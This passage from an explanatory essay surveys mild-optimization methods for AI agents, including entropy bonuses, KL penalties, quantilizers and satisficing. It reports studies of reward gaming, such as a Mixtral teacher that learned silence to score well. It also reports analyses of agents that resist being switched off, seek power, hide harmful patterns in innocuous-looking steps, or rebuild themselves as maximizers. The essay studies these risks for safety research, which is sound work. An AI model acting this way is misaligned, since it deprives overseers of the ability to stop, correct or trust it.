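where T is the number of steps, r is the original reward (which has to be positive) and H is the unpredictability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent's result on this reward sets a lower limit on its performance across a range of altered environments. The range is wider when the policy has more entropy.

In these environments, the transitions the agent was used to in training must not become too unlikely. In a simple example with random noise in the agent's movements, the range of environments includes somewhat more noise and a limited shift in where the agent ends up. It excludes any environment where a previously possible transition can no longer happen. Calculating the pessimistic reward usually requires a good model of the environment.

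Their simulations show why randomness can help. They trained robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to put a peg in a hole, and they looked for the most disruptive way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters. Neither coped with larger ones.

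Knowing many routes to its reward makes an agent more reliable at earning it, which is good only if the reward is right. The agent also becomes harder to stop, on purpose as well as by accident.

In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent acted less randomly near dangerous regions because the reward function included a large penalty for entering them. An ordinary agent with added noise sometimes entered these regions. A danger that the reward function left out would not have made the maximum-entropy agent act less randomly.

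### Splitting one option into a thousand

Entropy depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the designer of the four-action agent divides one of the actions into 1,000 variants that differ only in trivial details. At τ = 1.5, the maximum-entropy policy changes as follows:

| List of actions | Total probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| Four actions | 25% |
| 1,000 ways to idle | 15% |
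| 1,000 ways to do decent work | 5.5% |
| 1,000 ways to do good work | 0.1% |
| 1,000 ways to use the exploit | 99.7% |

The world and the proxy are the same in every row. A uniform chooser is most likely to pick whatever the designer has described in the most detail.

For a language model, the options are usually tokens, the pieces of words it builds text from. *Unexploitable search* warns that a model can raise its token entropy by varying the variable names in a program, which does not improve safety. If a program has ten variables and each has eight equally good names, choosing the names at random adds 30 bits of entropy without changing what the program does.

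The post therefore proposes training the model in a game. An opponent secretly picks a feature that a short prompt can describe, and the model then writes an answer. If the answer has that feature, the opponent wins by producing an answer without the feature that scores about as well. The model therefore has to vary features that people can describe briefly, and arbitrarily renaming variables doesn't count. One commenter objected that the opponent could also pick the absence of harm as its feature, which would reward the model for being harmful some of the time.

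A further problem with continuous actions is that their entropy depends on the units. A uniform distribution over a range of width w has entropy ln w. If a dose is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one gram, its entropy is 0 nats in grams and 6.9 nats in milligrams. An entropy floor of 0 nats, of the kind used in soft actor-critic, could therefore require a spread of one gram or only one milligram, depending on the unit. One of the robustness conditions in Eysenbach and Levine contains the term log 20 only because the actions in that example range from −10 to 10.

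Switching from grams to milligrams adds the same amount to every policy's entropy, so the most random policy stays the same. Switching from the dose to its logarithm changes which policy is most random. In the painkiller example, choosing uniformly among the effective doses causes an overdose 95% of the time, while choosing uniformly among their logarithms causes one 77% of the time. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and both policies are unsafe.

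KL divergence avoids these problems because redescribing the options changes the policy and the base distribution in the same way. If the designer splits the exploit into 1,000 variants and divides its base probability among them, the tilted policy still uses the exploit 6.1% of the time. A uniform base distribution brings the problems back, because what counts as uniform depends on how the options are listed.

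### Human behavior as the base distribution

A base distribution drawn from human behavior is a more sensible standard for what is normal. Doctors usually prescribe safe doses, so an agent that stays close to their prescriptions will rarely give an overdose, even if its proxy measures only pain relief. People also avoid many harms that nobody thought to include in the proxy. This is why a quantilizer needs a base distribution with low expected harm.

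But people make mistakes, and a proxy can reward those mistakes. If doctors sometimes prescribe too many painkillers and the proxy is based on pain relief, optimizing it makes overprescribing more common.

Human behavior may also be safe only at the speed people act. Suppose people make a certain mistake once in 10,000 decisions. Someone who makes 20 such decisions a day makes the mistake about once every 500 days and may have time to correct it. An agent that copies this behavior perfectly but makes a million decisions a day makes the mistake 100 times a day.

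Some actions are harmless only when few people take them. In MIRI's summary of the quantilizer proposal, an agent tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. One person selling some shares does no damage, but thousands of copies of an agent selling the same shares at once might.

Other actions are safe because of what people do next. An engineer who turns off an alarm to repair it will normally turn it back on. An agent that copies the first step but then does something else could leave a building unprotected, even though turning off the alarm was ordinary.

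The agent may also get into situations that the people it imitates never faced. *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its review of robot learning that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success, because the demonstrations may not cover the situations the robot meets. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* suggests having people take over partway through the AI's work, training an imitator on how they continue, and penalizing the AI for diverging from it. This would cover situations the AI itself gets into, but a reply points out that it needs a continuing supply of capable people and may limit the AI to roughly human ability.

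### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even good imitation data may not be enough. In practice, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to a model that has learned to predict people. The agent can still behave very differently from the people themselves, even though designers hope the penalty will stop it from doing anything those people wouldn't do.

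Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks very accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes does something the person would never do.

An imitator's probabilities reflect both how much people's actions vary and the imitator's uncertainty about what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to many actions that a person would never take. An agent seeking reward can make the most rewarding of these actions much more likely.

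Cohen and colleagues prove that this can go very far with an idealized imitator, which uses a method called Solomonoff induction. It considers every possible program for predicting what people do and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit halving a program's initial weight. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened before, then predicts reward-seeking behavior.
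2. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can rule out the longer one. If it needs 100 extra bits, it keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the shorter program's weight.
3. When the event happens, the agent can start seeking reward with a total KL divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats, for the rest of its existence.

A lifetime total of 69 nats is very little for an agent that makes millions of decisions. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

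A tighter budget helps, but it can still allow a switch that the imitator would almost never make. If the imitator makes the switch with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the earlier limit on rare events still allows an agent with a budget of 10 nats to make it with a probability of up to about 15%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would switch with a probability of at most 100 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, provided that it applies the cap to its whole course of action and not to each step separately.

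The theorem matters most for agents that seek nearly the highest possible reward, and Cohen and colleagues consider seeking that much reward dangerous in itself. A modest performance threshold reduces the pressure to do so, but the policy closest to the imitator might still switch occasionally, just as the tilted policy in the four-action example sometimes uses the exploit.

### The silent teacher

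Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was a second model's rating of how positive each of the student's replies was. The KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation was fixed at either 10 or 20 nats relative to the original Mixtral.

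The trained teachers learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teachers used most of their KL budget early to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added very little divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

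GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Original, 85% | Original, 71% |
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Original, 89% | Original, 96% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82% | 10-nat teacher, 86% |

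If an agent always behaves in a certain way and its KL divergence from the original model is at most 10 nats, the model must give that behavior a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who is trying to talk. They infer that the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the model, although they couldn't measure its distance from human behavior directly.

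In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token may therefore be misleading.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, the harm was mild, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

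Cohen and colleagues also wrote that every leading language model used a KL penalty toward a predictive model. That may no longer describe the field well. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that developers follow different practices when they can check answers automatically.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a more cautious one, which keeps a set of models of the person that are plausible given the data. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the cautious imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help.

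The new rule is summarized as "Don't do anything I mightn't do." If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The agent therefore can't do anything the person would never do.

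An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that requests for help become rare over time, but someone still has to be available to answer them. The rule could also stop the agent from using good methods that no person would have tried. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that approximation where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of what the person would do.

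## What changes when the agent acts over many steps?

When an agent acts over many steps, its actions affect which choices it will have later. An agent that maximizes the randomness of its whole course of action therefore has a reason to keep acting and to keep many choices available. An agent that minimizes KL divergence from a base distribution has no such reason, unless it needs more time to meet its performance threshold. Separately, a quantilizer's cap that is strict for one step can become very loose over a thousand steps.

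### Action entropy and path entropy

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a direction at every corner, and doors along the way sometimes jam. There are three ways to measure how random its behavior is:

- **Action entropy** is the unpredictability of its choice at one corner.
- **Path entropy that counts only the agent's choices** is the expected sum of the action entropies at all the corners it reaches.
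- **Path entropy that also counts the environment** adds the unpredictability of the doors.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so their logarithms add up. Let H(A|s) be the action entropy in situation s, and H(S′|s,a) the unpredictability of the next situation after action a. The path entropy that counts both is the expected value of

Σ (H(A|s) + H(S′|s,a)),

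where the sum runs over the steps. Without the second term, it counts only the agent's choices.

Counting the environment's randomness as well as the agent's own choices can make a large difference. A thorough shuffle of a deck of cards has about 226 bits of entropy, more than the agent would get from 200 free choices between two options. An agent that counts the environment's randomness would therefore rather shuffle the deck than make those choices, but it would gain nothing from shuffling if it counted only its own choices.

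Acting as randomly as possible at each step doesn't always maximize path entropy. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where an agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to a choice of two routes, and the other leads to a single route. Tossing a fair coin at each choice gives the routes probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, for a path entropy of 1.5 bits. If the agent instead takes the action with two routes two thirds of the time, all three routes are equally likely and path entropy reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits.

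Savas and colleagues want robots whose routes an observer can't predict, for example for security. They cite earlier work that maximizes a policy's entropy while keeping its expected total reward above a threshold, which is the same as the maximum-entropy proposal. They prove that this problem is convex, so a computer can find the best policy efficiently when the number of situations is manageable. The earlier work had described the problem as non-convex, which would have made it hard to solve reliably.

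### How future choices become valuable

Let V(s) be the greatest expected sum of action entropies, in nats, that the agent can still obtain from situation s. It is zero once the task has ended. Let Q(s,a) be the expected value of V in the situation that follows action a. The agent's best policy in s maximizes

Σ π(a|s) (Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)).

This has the same form as the single-choice problem, with Q in place of the proxy score, so the same Lagrange calculation gives

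π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)),

where both sums run over all the actions b available in s. The value of a situation is the "log-sum-exp" of the values of its actions. One can calculate it by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

In a deterministic environment, exp(V(s)) is the number of paths that start from s. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of paths that action leaves open, whether or not those paths are useful to anyone. As a result, every complete path is equally likely.

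To count the environment's randomness too, one adds H(S′|s,a) to Q(s,a). To include a proxy, one adds β times the score of each step. To minimize divergence from a base distribution γ instead of maximizing entropy, one weights each exponential by γ:

V(s) = ln Σ γ(b|s) exp(βU(s,b) + Q(s,b)).

If β is zero, this V is zero in every situation, because the base probabilities add up to 1. Having many future choices then has no value in itself, and the agent follows γ.

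### Stopping now or going on

Suppose an agent can stop now or go on to ten further choices, each among four actions. It stops on one path and continues on 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 others. Maximizing path entropy spreads the probability evenly over these 1,048,577 paths, so the agent stops about once in a million runs. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its first choice alone stops half the time. An agent that minimizes divergence from a base distribution also stops half the time if that distribution gives stopping a probability of one half.

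Intermediate cases arise if the agent discounts later choices, so that each one counts for only a fixed fraction of the one before:

| Weight of each choice relative to the one before | How often the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the first choice counts) | 1 run in 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 run in 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 run in 3,400 |
| 1 (all choices count equally) | 1 run in 1,048,577 |

A performance threshold may not change this. Suppose stopping scores 0 and the agent has the same four actions as before (idling, decent work, good work and the exploit). An agent that picks all paths with equal probability scores 32.5 on average, so a threshold of 6 has no effect on it. It almost never stops, and in 94% of runs it uses the exploit at least once.

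The threshold does affect how often the minimum-divergence agent stops. Suppose the base distribution stops half the time and otherwise chooses as in the four-action example. It averages about 3 points, and the agent copies it exactly at any threshold up to that level. At a threshold of 6, the agent stops only 17% of the time, because continuing raises its score while adding relatively little divergence. This pressure to continue comes from the proxy and is only as strong as the threshold requires.

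A designer could also reward stopping. If stopping scores 1, everything else scores 0 and the threshold is 0.9, even an agent that maximizes path entropy stops 90% of the time. A fixed reward weight would be much less reliable. With a weight of β = 2.2, an agent that considers only the entropy of its first choice would stop 90% of the time, but one that maximizes path entropy would stop only about once in 117,000 runs.

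The problem is worse if the task has no time limit. In another of Savas and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or leave for good, and it leaves with probability δ at each step. Its path entropy is 2 bits if δ is one half, 8.1 bits if δ is 1%, and 21 bits if δ is one in a million. The entropy grows without limit as δ approaches zero, but it is zero if δ is exactly zero, because an agent that never leaves is completely predictable. No policy therefore has the maximum entropy, since the agent can always increase its entropy by choosing a smaller δ. Savas and colleagues deal with this by limiting the expected time before leaving, or by requiring a specific amount of entropy instead of the maximum.

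### Causal entropic forces

Physicists have explored a similar idea without an agent that makes choices. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated objects under a force that pushes them toward states with more diverse futures. They measured this diversity by the entropy of the paths a system might take from its present state within a fixed time. This entropy includes the environment's randomness, and the force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic.

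The simulated objects had no goals, but some of their behavior looked purposeful:

- A particle moved to the center of its box, where it was farthest from the walls.
- A cart swung up a hanging pole and balanced it. An upright pole can easily move to any other angle, which keeps many futures available.
- A disc that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc trapped inside.
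- Two discs in separate compartments pushed down on two string handles together, which pulled an object within their reach.

These behaviors required a strong enough force and a long enough horizon. For the cart, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the same principle to groups. It describes a causal-entropic system as one that gives every available future path the same probability, like the agent that almost never stops.

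Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory doesn't explain their simulations. If a system's next state depends only on its present one, its path entropy is the sum of the unpredictability of each step. In their examples, the random noise has the same strength everywhere, so this sum is the same from every starting state and the force should be zero. Walls that objects bounce off don't change the result. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool use and the cooperation, but not the particle or the pole.

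This objection is a good reason not to treat the simulations as evidence for a general law of intelligence. It matters less for an agent that picks its own actions, because some situations offer more actions than others. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) also describes a measure related to the causal entropic force that excludes noise, meaning future variability the agent can't control, and counts only how the agent's own action changes what follows.

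### Maximum occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle does concern agents that choose. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose it as a theory of behavior in which the goal is to maximize path entropy, and food and other rewards matter only because they let an agent keep moving. Their agent maximizes a discounted sum of action entropy and environmental randomness, each with its own weight. They derive the same log-sum-exp recursion.

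A dead agent has only one option, to stay dead, so death has a value of zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their theory therefore contains an implicit survival instinct. An AI also has no further choices once its operators switch it off, so the same calculation would give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

In one simulation, an agent lived in four rooms, each with a little food. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. The maximum-occupancy agent visited all four rooms. An agent that maximized food mostly stayed near one source, and an agent that moved at random soon starved. When the maximum-occupancy agent was low on energy, it went to the food with almost no randomness. An agent with high path entropy can therefore behave predictably when its survival is at stake.

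Another simulation put a mouse, a cat and a single food source in a small arena. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food. It circled the obstacle clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse that earned a reward just for staying alive also learned to circle, but it went clockwise about 90% of the time. As in Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, the agent was harder to stop because it knew several routes.

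The method also worked for a simulated four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic and all rewards set to zero. The robot learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump. When it needed food to survive, it went straight to it, then wandered off after eating.

In other simulations, the entropy an agent maximizes also includes the environment's randomness. In one, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When only the agent's own choices counted, the fence was open about half the time, because operating it was one more thing the agent could do. When the pet's movements counted equally, the agent almost always left the fence open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, although the agent would also leave the fence open for a machine that moved at random.

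Agents that counted the environment's randomness spent more time in a noisy room, where every action had a random result. More farsighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents seem to have goals because they weigh long-term path entropy against being as random as possible at each step. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that get only noisy observations, and repeats that maximum-occupancy agents avoid terminal states.

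Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also considered minimizing KL divergence from a default policy, but rejected it as "self-defeating". With no rewards and a uniform default, the agent moves at random and does nothing to avoid death, because it values a situation with many available actions no more than one with few. This indifference makes the agent a poor model of animals, but it is an advantage for a designer who wants an agent that doesn't resist being stopped.

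### Disordering potential

SatisfIA's researchers treat the same path entropy as a danger. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* defines a situation's disordering potential as the greatest entropy of future events that the agent could cause from that situation. When this potential is low, the agent couldn't make the world very unpredictable even if it malfunctioned or wanted to. The paper relates this to fail-safe design and, more loosely, to power-seeking.

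The disordering potential follows the log-sum-exp recursion with the environment's randomness included. The recursion includes the entropy of the agent's actions as well as that of the resulting states, so it gives the entropy of the states alone only if each action can be determined from the state it led to. Otherwise it overstates that entropy.

In the stopping example, continuing has a disordering potential of 20 bits and stopping has none. A maximum-occupancy agent would value those 20 bits, while a SatisfIA agent would count them against continuing. If the SatisfIA agent weights each option by exp(−0.1D), where D is the disordering potential in bits, it stops 88% of the time.

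The paper advises against fully minimizing any such criterion and suggests this kind of soft weighting instead. In the pet and fence example, an agent that minimized its disordering potential without limit would have a reason to lock the fence for good, because confining the pet makes the future more predictable, and people are a source of unpredictability too.

### Quantilizing one step at a time

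A quantilizer that acts over many steps can apply its cap to the whole course of action or to each step separately. Taylor shows the difference with two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and γ is uniform over that range. Suppose q is one eighth.

If the agent quantilizes the pair of games together, it picks at random among all pairs of numbers that add up to at least 1.5. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, which happens once in 64 times under γ. Quantilizing the pair then causes harm one time in eight, which is 8 times as often as γ, as the guarantee allows. Quantilizing each game separately causes harm every time, which is 64 times as often as γ.

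Over n steps, an agent can make some courses of action up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as they are under γ. Even if it chooses each step from the better half of γ, this factor can reach a million after twenty steps. To limit the factor to 10 over 1,000 steps, with the same cap at every step, the agent would have to accept the top 99.77% of actions each time.

Such an agent would hardly optimize at all. Suppose the scores of the 1,000 steps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Rejecting the worst 0.23% of actions at each step raises the expected total by about 7 points, while picking from the top tenth of whole courses of action raises it by about 55 with the same guarantee. But ranking whole courses of action requires planning far ahead, and an agent may not have a good enough model of its environment to do that.

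Quantilizing each step separately is safe on the assumption that the harms of different steps add up. The expected harm of each step is then at most 1/q times its level under γ, so the same is true of the total. Taylor warns that this assumption can fail badly. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share of a company's stock every minute, where γ gives buying and selling equal probability. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program.

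The AI could trade in a pattern that spells out the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under γ, so if harms added up, the AI would be at most twice as harmful. But the whole pattern could be up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely. The example shows that the additive assumption permits this pattern, though Taylor doesn't suggest that quantilizing each trade separately would produce it. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption could allow ordinary step-by-step quantilizing while ruling out such patterns.

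### Quantilal control

Another approach is to limit how the agent divides its time between situations. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for this, based on Kosoy's earlier theory of "quantilal" policies. The theory assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the designer knows how it works. Each state may have a hidden penalty that the reward leaves out. The expected total of these penalties under a base policy, with later ones counting less, is at most a known amount η.

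For example, suppose a robot spends 1% of its time in a workshop under the base policy and 20% under the new policy. Any hidden penalty for being in the workshop then becomes 20 times as large. If no other state has a higher ratio, the new policy's expected penalty is at most 20η. A quantilal policy maximizes the guaranteed value

expected reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any state).

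This has the same form as the guarantee for a single choice. The ratio doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps, because it compares time spent in states rather than the probabilities of whole paths. If each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor, there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find an exact one in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

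Whether this handles the stock-trading case depends on what counts as a state. If the state contains only the current share price, no state has the penalty, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the state contains the whole file of recorded trades, a completed file that encodes the dangerous program is a state with an enormous ratio, and the policy has to avoid it. But there are more than 2^1,000,000 such files, too many for any algorithm that examines each state. The guarantee is therefore most useful when harms depend on a few facts that a designer can include in the state.

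### Passing the threshold from step to step

A threshold on the total score doesn't determine how much the agent should score at each step or how it should respond to good or bad luck. If the threshold applies only to the average total as calculated at the start, the minimum-divergence policy uses the same β at every step. Points already scored multiply the weights of all remaining options by the same factor, which cancels out, so those points don't affect what the agent does next.

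Suppose an agent makes ten choices among the four actions, and its total must average 15 points. It uses β ≈ 0.70 each time, so the exploit has a probability of 6.1% at every choice. Even if the exploit earns it 10 points on the first choice, the agent is just as likely to use the exploit again on the second. The probabilities also stay the same if it falls behind.

An agent that recalculates after every choice changes its policy according to its score so far. If it scores 10 on its first choice, it needs only 5 more points from the other nine. The base distribution averages slightly more than that, so the agent can follow γ for the rest of the task. If it instead does decent work nine times in a row, it has 9 points and needs an average of 6 from its last choice, so it uses the exploit 55% of the time. Recalculating therefore makes the agent milder after a high score and more likely to use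 the exploit after a run of low ones. It also can't lower the expected divergence over the whole task, because the policy with a constant β already has the least of any policy that averages 15.

For a single performance measure, SatisfIA's algorithm calculates the lowest and highest expected totals possible from each situation and gives the agent a target between them. When chance determines the next situation, the new target keeps the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

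Suppose an action has an even chance of earning a 10-point bonus. Either way, the agent can then earn from 0 to 10 more points. The expected total can be anywhere from 5 to 15, and the target is 10, halfway between. SatisfIA's agent aims for 5 more points whether or not it got the bonus, so it ends with about 15 points or about 5, which averages 10. An agent that had to reach 10 points in every case would need no more points after getting the bonus, but without it would need all 10 remaining points and would have to maximize.

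SatisfIA's rule avoids that, but unlucky runs can fall well short of the target. The agent does adjust its target for points that are certain. If it needs 14 points and an action is sure to earn 6, its next target is 8.

The agent can also start with a range of acceptable totals, such as anything above a threshold. At first it is a satisficer, so maximizing is acceptable. As the task goes on, the algorithm shifts and shrinks the range to fit what is possible in each new situation. If the upper end falls below the highest total the agent could reach, maximizing from then on is no longer acceptable, even though the original threshold allowed it. The algorithm guarantees that the expected total stays within the original range if the agent's model of the environment is correct and the agent never returns to an earlier state.

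## Would such an agent still seek power or build a maximizer?

Such an agent might do either. Staying active and gaining resources help with most goals, so an agent that chooses at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold will often pick one that requires them. Maximizing the entropy of its own actions can also encourage it to build a maximizer, because the agent can then act randomly while the maximizer earns the required score. Staying close to a base distribution of people who rarely seek power or build maximizers protects better, provided those people already come close to meeting the threshold.

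### Pac-Man and the ghost

The usual argument that AI agents will seek power is that power is useful. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, an agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources and information give it more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents that don't maximize have a similar tendency, even though the usual argument seems to be about maximizers, which pursue every advantage they can get.

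In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player's goal is one of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer dies in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four. Each goal that makes death best can be turned into two that make survival best, by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

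The table gives the probability that the player survives under different decision rules. The last row applies the maximum-entropy rule to the same example.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize value | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimize value | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax with β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
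| Most entropy with an average of at least 8 | 32% | 76% | 92% |

The probability of survival averages two thirds in every row, because shuffling the values gives each of the three outcomes an average probability of one third, and two of them require survival. If there were 1,000 ways to survive and one way to die, the average would be 99.9%.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the outcomes that require survival contain n copies of those that don't. They prove that, for every goal, at least n times as many of the goal's permutations make a retargetable rule strictly favor survival as make it strictly favor death. The satisficer in the fourth row favors survival in two cases, is indifferent in four and never favors death.

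Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, minimizers, softmax choosers, satisficers that pick uniformly among acceptable options, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. A more general theorem covers any rule whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, including the most random choice of outcome above a performance threshold.

Having more options isn't quite enough, because they must also be copies of the alternative. Suppose going right gives the player a 70% chance of one fruit and a 30% chance of the other, and the player can only choose which fruit is more likely. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximizer now prefers death in four of the six possible orders. For instance, when death is worth 9, the best gamble on fruit is worth only 7.

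### What "most" ranges over

"Most" here means most permutations of each goal, counted equally. Designers don't pick goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Nearly all shuffled versions of the goal of having a clean kitchen reward some arbitrary state of the world that nobody would ask for. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a real agent will seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems fail to establish the kind of power-seeking that would lead AI systems to disempower humanity.

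The theorem's definition of power is also very broad. An agent seeks power if it moves to situations from which it could do well on a wide range of goals, so even dodging a ghost counts. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that people will build dangerous power-seeking agents. They also point out that some power-seeking is welcome, as when a map-making robot avoids being deactivated.

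Still, the result is evidence against the idea that settling for less than the maximum would alone remove the tendency. On average over permutations, an agent that picks at random from the outcomes above a threshold has the tendency as strongly as a maximizer does.

Whether such an agent seeks power depends heavily on what it randomizes over. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. They also discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. An agent that picks its action uniformly at random climbs down one time in five. An agent that picks a final screen uniformly at random and then works out how to reach it almost always climbs down, because most reachable screens lie beyond the first room. High action entropy in a single situation therefore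 doesn't imply power-seeking, although path entropy gives an agent a reason to avoid stopping.

A weak agent may therefore also look safer than its decision rule is. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room whatever the reward, so changing its goal can't redirect it to the rest of the temple. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

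### Bases that already accept being stopped

A base distribution can remove the tendency because it can favor some outcomes regardless of their value. Suppose that in the original Pac-Man example, γ meets the ghost 98% of the time and gets each fruit 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then survives at most 4% of the time, whatever the outcomes are worth. The policy that averages at least 5 with the least KL divergence from γ matches γ when death is worth 5 or 10. When death is worth 0, it survives 52% of the time, because following γ would not reach the threshold.

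If we replace the ghost with operators who want to switch the agent off, the agent resists them only when its threshold requires it, which is what a designer would want.

But γ also has to be safe among the behaviors that accomplish the task. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does what the designer wants, and a tenth of those plans involve seizing resources. Under γ, the agent carries out one of these resource-seizing plans only once in 10,000 runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 accomplishes the task every time, but it seizes resources in one run out of ten.

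### Heitzig's reply

Heitzig accepts the counting argument for maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, but doubts that it applies to SatisfIA's agents, which don't choose their plans uniformly at random. Turner has also claimed that no rule based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power, but Heitzig suspects this claim tacitly assumes a uniformly random choice.

That suspicion is mistaken, because the general theorem requires only that the choice depend on expected utilities. But Heitzig is right that the theorem needn't apply to an agent with explicit safety criteria. Such an agent considers what a plan does as well as how much it scores, and permuting the goal doesn't change the safety criteria.

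Suppose the Pac-Man satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and prefers the ghost whenever it is acceptable. It dies in four of the six cases and survives only in the two where death is worth 0. The tendency has reversed, even though the threshold is the same.

The agent isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its criteria have to cover power-seeking in whatever form it takes, and they can help only if some acceptable plan avoids it. Heitzig would like criteria that measure the agent's power or control at each step, though an agent that tried as hard as possible to minimize its power might cause harm in other ways.

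### Satisficers that become maximizers

An agent can also meet its threshold by handing the job to a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a self-improving satisficer can easily do this by turning itself into one. A maximizer of U gets at least as high an expected U as a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, becoming a maximizer meets it too. Becoming a maximizer might also be easier, since the plan could be complicated and the change to its own code simple.

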